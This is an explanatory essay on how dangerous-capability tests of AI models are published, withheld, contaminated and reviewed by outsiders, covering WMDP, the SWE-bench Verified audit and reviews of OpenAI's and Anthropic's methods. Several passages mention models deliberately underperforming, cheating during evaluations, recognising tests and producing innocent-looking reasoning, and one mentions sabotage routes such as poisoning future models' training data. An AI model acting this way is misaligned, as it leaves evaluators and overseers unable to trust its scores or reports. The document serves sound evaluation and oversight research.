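A tester can also design questions that are safe to publish in the first place. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They released 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which had cost more than $200,000 to develop, because they thought that private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. (The version that researchers used in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) has 3,668.)

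The questions cover knowledge that comes before the most dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it, instead of testing the most dangerous knowledge directly. As with other easy tests, a low score is more informative than a high one, since a model may answer questions about the parts correctly and still be unable to combine them.

Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive, based on the experts' own view of the risks. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the questions against American export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods.

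The screening removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Each of the two models it tested scored about the same on the public and private questions, both before and after a procedure designed to remove hazardous knowledge. This suggests that the public questions were a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones. However, the team tested only two models, and both sets were multiple-choice, so the comparison can't show that either set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

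Publication also had a direct defensive use. Li and colleagues used the benchmark to develop the removal procedure, which cut the larger model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9% (guessing would give 25%). That model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, but in the smaller model the procedure also removed much harmless knowledge of virology and computer security.

WMDP shows that a public test of hazardous knowledge is possible. For its biology topics, the team favoured material that was unlikely to add much risk, including knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online. But such questions can't show whether a model knows the rarer things that a competent attacker would still be missing, so testers will probably continue to need some private questions.

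*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a human trial, reports aggregated results on how much AI helped novices but leaves out operational and instructional details. The researchers argued that hiding the finding altogether would have made it harder to prepare safeguards.

### The dispute over H5N1

Pannu and colleagues argue that AI testers should learn from biologists' long experience with research that could be misused. The best-known dispute began in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

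In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Health agencies and flu researchers with a good reason to see the full papers would receive them separately. This arrangement is essentially the middle tier of the Frontier Model Forum's scheme.

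The plan failed largely because nobody had a working system for distributing the details separately. Somebody would have had to decide which flu laboratories qualified, and then keep them from leaking the details. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. The teams revised their manuscripts, and Fouchier clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. In March the board reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

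The absence of a known attack since then doesn't prove that publication was safe, and ten years without a known incident would likewise be weak evidence that an AI model is safe. The dispute does show that a middle tier needs a list of recipients, a secure channel and someone in charge before the first hard case. Pannu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers could use private, secure infrastructure to share their biosecurity tests with one another and with governments.

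The comparison with AI is also limited because the hazardous details in the flu papers were the method, and a scientist could not check the result without them. In most AI evaluations, the hazardous details can be separated from the method. For example, a reviewer can assess a virology test's scoring, expert comparison and statistics without learning which virus the questions concern.

### Nuclear tests that even the developer cannot see

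Tests of nuclear knowledge are the most secret. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists test Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, and the government classifies the content. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the agency.

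Here the government withholds the details from the company, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. This removes one conflict of interest, because the NNSA doesn't sell the model. But it also means that very few people could notice a bad question or a poor scoring rule, and Anthropic's staff couldn't without the right clearance.

A classified test can still lead to something useful. Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. Outsiders can see what the safeguard is for and how well its makers think it works, but not the knowledge behind it.

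Classified testing could also spread to biology. Pannu and colleagues note that a US national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the Department of Defense to advance classified tests of whether AI models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. Biology is much more public than weapons physics and has many more peaceful uses, so classifying a whole biological evaluation would conceal many harmless details along with the dangerous ones.

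### Who decides what to remove?

The developer usually decides what to withhold from its own reports. It is well qualified to do so, since its staff know the model's weaknesses and often include biosecurity specialists. But it also has a conflict of interest, because a redaction can hide either a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell which. The company can also decide what governments receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, recognisably Google DeepMind's, which says the company "aim[s] to share" information with authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and lists what this information "may include".

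Some developers have begun to let outsiders check their redactions. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that under its April 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to minimizing redactions in its public risk reports and giving external reviewers private versions. Those reviewers can see whether a redaction hides hazardous information or a weak argument. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also let a confidential panel decide that material is not sensitive enough to withhold. Without that power, reviewers who find that a redacted passage is harmless may have no way to get it published.

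Independent reviewers have their own biases. An agency that releases something dangerous can expect public blame, but few people will ever hear about an error that stayed secret because the agency was too careful. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that US oversight of risky pathogen research drew criticism for keeping its risk assessments and the assessors' identities from the public. The center recommends publishing some information about AI tests and giving some non-governmental experts secure access to the rest.

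Developers may also stay silent because they fear legal action or damage to their reputation. Participants at the risk-modeling workshop asked what would protect a company that disclosed a dangerous scenario before it had a remedy. Without some protection, a company has a strong reason not to share the scenario in writing. The law on redaction differs between jurisdictions, but this incentive exists everywhere.

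Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a formal procedure for adjudicating information hazards, as part of a wider code for safety research. A modest version would need only a short public entry for each redaction, stating what kind of material is missing and roughly how much, whether the reason is misuse or commercial value, who made the decision, which outsider has read the original, and when somebody will reconsider it. The review date matters because a technique that was new and dangerous in one year may be in standard textbooks three years later, when redacting it would protect only the developer.

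## Does publishing a test spoil it?

Publishing a test question can make the test less accurate, so a question may be worth keeping secret even if it would be useless to an attacker. The question can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to the test. Models can also learn to detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

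The evidence for contamination is clearest for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks. It measures ordinary coding ability, but OpenAI tracks that ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It solves the task if the new code passes checks that it can't see.

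OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Eighteen months later, it stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind that decision.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden checks required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 26, the checks covered features missing from the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

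The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked the ones its model had trouble with. But 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

Some models knew details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Memory may not explain all 31 successes, but together they account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

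OpenAI then looked for contamination more broadly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the details of each task, including the correct fix. One AI judge graded how much each model remembered, and for the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini produced a fix with the right line numbers.

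This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but weaker evidence of how much their scores were inflated, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model remembered. The fixes were also on public websites before anyone built a test from them, so they could have entered the training data even if the list of 500 tasks had stayed secret. A test that experts write from unpublished material, such as OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, doesn't start with this problem.

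OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination using the same procedure. It has since audited SWE-bench Pro too. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the scores of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rise that fast could reflect better models, exposure to the tasks or both, and public scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

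### Tuning a model to the test

A developer can tune a model to a test without training it on any of the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and each has an independent 70% chance of getting each question right on the invented 400-question test. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring version, its score will be about 74% on average, although it's no better than the other 19. A developer that preferred a low score could get about 66% on average by keeping the lowest-scoring version.

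A low score on a dangerous-capability test, unlike one on a coding test, makes a model easier to release, so developers have an incentive to tune the model to appear safe. A developer might train it to refuse questions that resemble the published ones, or to forget the facts needed to answer them. This training is a real safeguard if it also makes the model less useful to an attacker who asks other questions. Otherwise, it lowers the score but leaves the danger about the same.

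Contamination raises a dangerous-capability score, so the developer may add unnecessary safeguards, which is expensive but seldom disastrous. Tuning a model to appear safe can lead the developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, which is a much worse mistake. Known contamination can also contribute to that mistake, because a developer that dislikes a high score can blame it on leaked questions.

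Hiding a test from the public does little to stop its owner from tuning a model to it. OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench and runs it on its own models, so its staff could tune a model to the questions even if nobody else saw them, though there is no sign that they have. Secrecy gives the AI Security Institute's tests more protection because the institute can keep its questions from the developers it tests.

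### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may refuse more often or follow rules more carefully than it would in normal use, or it may answer badly on purpose. Testers might not notice, as OpenAI found when it told Astra to underperform covertly.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI studied a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers usually detect this awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down.

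Models' rising awareness of tests doesn't by itself show that publication is the cause. A model could learn what well-known tests look like from descriptions in its training data. It could also learn to spot tests from practice, since developers train models on large numbers of artificial tasks that a program scores. To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data include published descriptions of certain tests, then compare how often each copy recognises those tests. Without such a comparison, rising awareness is a weak reason to keep a method secret.

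The details most likely to let a model recognize a test are probably superficial, such as an invented company name, a standard opening instruction or an unusual arrangement of files. A developer can leave these out of its report and still describe the threat model, the scoring rule and the human experts.

### Publishing half the questions

The usual remedy is to publish the procedure and some sample questions but withhold the rest. If the published sample is large enough and chosen at random, the tester can also measure how much publication has distorted the scores.

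Suppose that the developer of the invented test splits its 400 questions at random into 200 that it publishes and 200 that it keeps secret. A later model scores 82% on the published questions and 70% on the secret ones. The halves should be about equally hard, so the 12-point gap suggests that the model benefited from publication. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester calculates its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

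SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With the scores above, the formula gives

√[(0.82 × 0.18)/200 + (0.70 × 0.30)/200] ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. The gap is 2.8 times as large as this, and chance would produce one that big less than once in 200 comparisons. With only 50 questions in each half, the standard error would be 8.5 points. Chance would then produce a 12-point gap about one time in six, so the same two scores would settle little.

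Small distortions are hard to detect even with a long test. At scores around 70%, the tester would need roughly 1,000 questions in each half for a 4-point gap to be twice its standard error.

The tester should compare the score on the 200 secret questions with the danger threshold, because that score is less likely to be inflated. It is also less precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points either way, compared with 4.5 for all 400 questions.

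Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply when METR counted only its private tasks. Contamination of the public tasks could explain the fall, but the private tasks might simply be harder for AI models. Splitting tasks randomly into public and private sets helps rule out the second explanation.

Comparing the two halves could also show whether a developer had trained its model to fail the published questions, because the model would score lower on those than on the secret ones. But a model that refused all laboratory questions would do equally badly on both halves, and so might a model that recognised the test by its format. The gap would then be near zero, which would look reassuring. Holding out questions can therefore reveal contamination and narrow tuning, but it does very little to detect evaluation awareness.

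### Marker strings and new questions

Testers can also try to keep published questions out of the training data. OpenAI recommends password protection for test files and strict use of canary strings. A canary string is a long, random sequence of characters that testers put in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a document that included it. The method depends on developers filtering their data, and it fails if somebody discusses a question online without including the string.

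Secret questions can eventually leak too, because a tester who runs them on a developer's computers has to trust the developer not to record them. Testers can replace some of the questions after each round. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester should run an earlier model on both sets before comparing scores from different years. Writing new questions also takes experts' time, and few people are qualified to write hard ones about virology.

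The main drawback of holding out questions, as FrontierMath does with most of its problems, is that the public can't check them for errors. SWE-bench Verified is public, so any programmer can look up its faulty tasks and decide whether OpenAI's criticism is fair. But those tasks weren't fixed quickly even though they were public, and OpenAI needed several large rounds of expert review to find the faults.

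A reasonable compromise would be to publish the retired questions, except any that could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders could check the published questions for errors and estimate how many errors the current secret ones contain, assuming the same kind of experts wrote both sets with the same care. Proving to outsiders that a model got a particular score on the secret questions is a separate technical problem.

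### How the Federal Reserve kept its bank stress tests partly secret

Bank regulators have faced a similar dilemma. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs an annual stress test that estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession. It withheld many details of its models, partly to stop banks from tailoring their holdings to the models, but has now decided to publish those details.

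The Federal Reserve's governing Board writes a scenario with, for example, rising unemployment and falling house prices. It puts the scenario and data about each bank into 21 component models, which together project the bank's capital (roughly, the funds it has to absorb losses) over nine quarters. The result helps to set how much capital the bank must hold:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

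Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank whose capital falls from 12% to 9% in the test and that plans dividends worth 0.5% would need a buffer of 3.5%.

A bank that knows how the Federal Reserve's stress-test models work can look for their mistakes. Suppose the models predict losses of 4% on each of two types of loan, but the bank's own analysts expect 8% on the second type, which pays more interest. The bank could shift its lending to the second type and earn more without needing a larger capital buffer, although it would be more likely to fail in a real recession. In its 2019 *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models*, the Federal Reserve Board explained that full disclosure could let banks change their test results without changing their risks. The Board also worried that banks might end up with similar holdings and so be exposed to the same losses.

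As a compromise that year, the Federal Reserve (2019) agreed to release ranges of loss rates for the banks' actual loans and the loss rates its models predicted for portfolios of hypothetical loans. This was similar to publishing sample questions, because outsiders could see roughly how the models behaved without seeing the equations.

The timetable also protected the test. The Board applied the main scenario to the holdings each bank had on 31 December, and had until 15 February to announce the scenario. Banks therefore generally learned it too late to change the holdings being tested.

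### The decision to publish the models

The biggest banks had long wanted more disclosure. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit over the opaque stress test models and their volatile results prompted the Federal Reserve Board to act. In October 2025 the Board voted 6–1 to propose a much more open system. Its proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), invited comments on full documentation of the models, including their equations, variables, coefficients and limitations. The Board would update this documentation every year, and the public could comment on each year's scenarios and on any important change to the models.

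The Board expected publication to make the test fairer and more accountable, and to help banks plan. It also hoped that academics, analysts and banks would suggest improvements. Governor Stephen Miran supported the proposal because the test "has not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide", according to American Banker.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against it, gave ten objections. He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and would temporarily adjust their books to look safer (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). He expected them to object only to the parts of the models that raised their capital requirements, which would gradually make the test easier. He also feared that the annual consultation would make the models slow to change, and that banks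 would copy the Board's models and neglect their own risk analysis. If the critics turned out to be right, the Board could not take the information back.

Barr pointed out the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't estimate how much this would reduce capital. That is a serious omission, since preventing gaming was the main reason for secrecy. His largest figure is for proposed changes to three groups of models, which he calculated would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in recent tests. Those changes would make the test more lenient even if the models stayed secret, so this figure doesn't measure the harm from publication. The Board also argued that changes to another model would largely offset the effect of these changes.

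The consultation did slow things down. The Federal Reserve (2026) generally kept the 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments. The Board also moved to keep banks' capital buffers at their existing levels. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening. One delayed year is limited evidence of stagnation, because the first consultation covered all the models at once, while later ones only need to cover important changes.

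The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). They are largely the same as the proposals, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). From 2028 the Board will average each bank's two latest results. It expects the whole package to halve the year-to-year variation in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

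Campbell reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, attributed two new provisions to public comments. The final rules also put banks with large trading businesses through two different market shocks each year and count the one that causes the bigger loss. This could make it harder for banks to tailor themselves to the test, because a bank that prepares for one shock may do badly in the other. The first test under the new rules is in 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much banks will exploit what they have learned.

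### What carries over to AI tests

The Federal Reserve used to keep its stress-test models secret from the banks it was testing. That is a much better precedent for an outside tester, such as the AI Security Institute, than for an AI developer, because a developer that tests its own system already knows everything about the test, even if it withholds the test from the public.

Publishing the Board's models also reveals more than publishing an AI test's method. A bank with the equations can estimate its result before it decides what to hold. A developer that knows only the threshold, the number of experts and the scoring rule can't do this without the questions. It could still exploit some scoring rules. For instance, if refusals count as wrong answers, a developer can lower the score by training the model to refuse more often. But a developer that wrote the rule already knows this, and publishing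 the rule lets readers notice the weakness.

AI testers could usefully copy the Federal Reserve's old timetable. A developer would give an outside tester a fixed version of its model. The tester would then draw 200 questions at random from a larger secret collection, run them, and publish the harmless ones with the results. The developer could not have tuned that version to questions it had never seen, and the public could check the published ones for errors. But if the developer changed the model before release, the tester would need to draw a new set.

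## How can outsiders review a method without holding the weights?

How much access reviewers need depends on whether they are judging the design of a test, checking what happened when the developer ran it, or running a test themselves. Only reviewers who run a test need to use the model. They can send it new questions through an API, an interface that lets outsiders use the model while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

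### What each kind of review can detect

| Task | What the reviewer needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the design | Documents: threat model, tasks, elicitation plan, scoring rule, comparison group, threshold | Undefined terms, unfair comparisons, arbitrary thresholds, conclusions stronger than the test supports | Whether the developer followed the plan; errors in questions and answers the reviewer never sees |
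| Reading transcripts and raw scores | The model's saved answers and their grades, preferably with its reasoning | Grading errors, miscounts, broken tools, cheating, refusals counted as ignorance | What better elicitation would have brought out; runs the developer left out |
| Running a test | The model, through an interface, and enough time | Results that don't repeat, weak elicitation, abilities the developer didn't test | Abilities the reviewer also fails to bring out; whether the task resembles the real danger |

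A reviewer with only the documents for the invented 400-question test could ask why the threshold is the experts' average and whether troubleshooting is what holds a novice back, but couldn't tell whether the grading program worked.

The saved answers would help a reviewer check the grading. Suppose the reviewer takes a random 60 of the 120 answers marked wrong and finds that nine were right, because the model wrote out the correct option and the grading program looked only for its letter. About 18 of the 120 were then probably right, which would raise the score from 70% to about 74.5%. The reviewer should also check some of the answers marked right, since a faulty grader can also accept wrong answers. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because they could infer little about the rest from 60 answers that the developer picked.

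Reviewers can find out what the model would do with a better prompt or more attempts only by running it again. Repeating the developer's own test mostly catches mistakes in how the developer ran it, while a stronger test can show that the developer underestimated the model. Reviewers don't need permission to run a model whose weights are public. METR, for example, lists its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models in *Featured Research* as having had no company involvement. For an unreleased model, the developer decides what the reviewer can do.

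### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Jacob Charnock and four colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for this access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about it and time separately. For the model itself, they distinguish three depths of access:

- **Black-box:** the reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs. This can include a helpful-only version, the model's raw reasoning, earlier versions from training, and the ability to turn safety filters off.
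- **Grey-box:** the reviewer also gets a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can train it further on chosen data.
- **White-box:** the reviewer can see and change the model's internal calculations, choose the objective for further training, and test the safety filters separately.

Even white-box access doesn't require handing over the weights. The developer can offer it through an API or on its own premises.

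The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own tests, and its safety measures. For the developer's tests, minimal information might be a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Substantial information includes the method, sample size and margins of error, and comprehensive information includes full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to draw out harmful behaviour.

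Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. They match the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify the methods.

| Level | Model access | Information | Wording in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
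| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The match with the code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

The levels are a useful shorthand, but they hide some differences that matter to readers. An evaluator with an ordinary account and one with a helpful-only model and its raw reasoning both have black-box access, although the second can draw much stronger conclusions. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol also counts as black-box in this taxonomy, even though OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, all through an API.

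The levels also group the developer's transcripts with white-box access. Reviewers can read transcripts without access to the model, so a developer could share them long before it is ready to expose the model's internal calculations. A report on an outside review should therefore list what the reviewers received as well as the access level.

### Refusals, reasoning and further training

A helpful-only model lets a reviewer distinguish refusal from inability. The invented model refused 40 of its 400 questions, so without refusals it would score between 70% and 80%. A helpful-only run would replace that range with an actual score.

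Reading a model's reasoning can help explain a low score. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review detected many cases of cheating, which might have looked like ordinary successes and failures from the final answers alone.

This evidence is weaker if the developer has trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. METR therefore asks developers to confirm facts about training that it can't see for itself.

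Further training gives a reviewer a better estimate of the most a model could do. Training on a few hundred worked examples may bring out an ability that no prompt did. The result is most relevant when attackers could do the same training, because the weights are public or the company lets customers fine-tune the model. If outsiders can't retrain the model, the result overstates what an ordinary user could get from it but is a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

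Grey-box access can also reveal rare behaviour. Suppose a model picks a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A reviewer who asks 300 times has a 97% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the model's probabilities could find it without waiting for it to appear, at least for short answers. This works less well when a model reasons at length first, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning.

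### How long reviewers get

The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who give the time as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and try obvious prompts, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. A short evaluation is still informative if it finds a dangerous ability, but it is only weak evidence of safety if it finds none.

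Outside reviewers have had varying amounts of time in 2026. METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February and returned its first review two weeks later. That work was mostly reading and asking questions. METR's assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) ran from 16 February to 16 March, about 20 working days, but it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Security Institute did not finish its agent tests of GPT-6 Astra because it had limited time with the model.

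Longer access can delay a release and takes up the developer's staff time. The model may also change during those 20 days, so the evaluators could be testing a version that nobody uses. That is a reason to test again after a large change, but hardly justifies giving evaluators only a week.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. A model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and structure, and access to its internal calculations might let someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

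Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks with safeguards from other industries:

- keeping the model on the developer's servers and recording what evaluators do;
- giving evaluators temporary accounts with only the access they need;
- showing the most sensitive documents in a supervised room;
- screening the evaluators and requiring them to sign confidentiality agreements.

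Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. They suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly with auditors. Cryptography and secure hardware might eventually reduce the need for trust, but some of these tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

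These safeguards are more convincing against theft than against the transfer of know-how, because evaluators will still remember what they learned after their accounts expire. Most worries about model access don't arise when reviewers only read a method or a set of transcripts, though these can also contain secrets and hazardous details. For dangerous-capability evaluations, developers could therefore offer these two kinds of review more widely than access to the model's internals.

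Confidentiality agreements can also limit what reviewers tell the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes parts of its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors must get written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published terms don't limit its approval to those grounds. Where necessary, the company also agrees not to retain testers' data.

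### The review of OpenAI's method for gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Anyone could then retrain them, so testing them only as released would have missed much of the danger. OpenAI needed to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method, malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, to remove its refusals. It then trained one version on biological tasks with web browsing and another on cybersecurity challenges. Neither version reached "High", the capability level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

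OpenAI asked outsiders to review this method rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the reviewers as METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

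The early results and transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model given the same kind of training, so the reviewers could suggest changes before OpenAI finished its experiments on gpt-oss. This resembles a registered report, a type of journal article whose plan is reviewed before the researchers collect the data. Reviewing at this stage is more useful than finding a flaw after the expensive work is over.

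METR (2025) explains that its recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert comparison, so a faulty ProtocolQA score could have decided whether OpenAI rated a model as "High".

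| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- |
| Check that ProtocolQA is robust | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published a plot for one test |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Defined the threat model in the paper |
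| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Explain and justify the criteria for "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

In response to the reviewers, OpenAI also added a new laboratory troubleshooting test with uncontaminated questions. This was evidently TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI was still using a year later for GPT-6 Astra.

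OpenAI says it clarified the criteria covered by the last recommendation in the table, but METR counts that recommendation as only partly addressed. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The model card gives comparison scores for individual tests, but a reader can't tell how many of them a model would have to beat.

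OpenAI's and METR's totals don't match either. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says it adopted 11, including nine of 12 urgent ones. METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17, but METR's own table shows eight adopted and one partly addressed. If METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers submitted five, so at most 11 could be urgent, not 12. Perhaps OpenAI split or reclassified some of them. A public list of every recommendation would resolve these discrepancies.

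OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted more tests in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from rerunning everything that way. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because no other test measured quite the same ability. The third rejected recommendation was to estimate how much an open model could help with questions that closed models refuse.

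METR reviewed the methodology without training or running any of the models, so it couldn't confirm that OpenAI had trained them as hard as it said. SecureBio separately tested an adversarially trained version and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that SecureBio had not retrained, but was less reliable than o3. This was useful independent evidence about the model's biology capabilities, but it couldn't show whether another way of training would have produced a more dangerous model.

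The review had much in common with journal peer review, including written criticism, revisions and public replies to some of the objections. But at a journal, an editor decides whether the authors have answered the reviewers. Here OpenAI set the scope and decided which answers were good enough. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which came out 11 weeks after the weights were released. METR did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

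### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

Anthropic gave METR more information for a different kind of review. In a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the models sabotaging people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument covered nine possible routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It relied on capability tests and on evidence about the models' goals and Anthropic's monitoring.

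METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR saw. METR received the full text of the risk report, the version with Anthropic's proposed redactions, an internal team's criticism of the report, sample data from earlier tests and some of the evidence behind a previous decision about Opus 4's autonomy. It could also question Anthropic's staff.

METR had to judge the redactions as well as the argument. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and the redactions concerned training data filtering, training methods, differences between models, and internal research. METR asked what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding it were sound, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the loss of transparency, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions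 fairly small and justified on balance.

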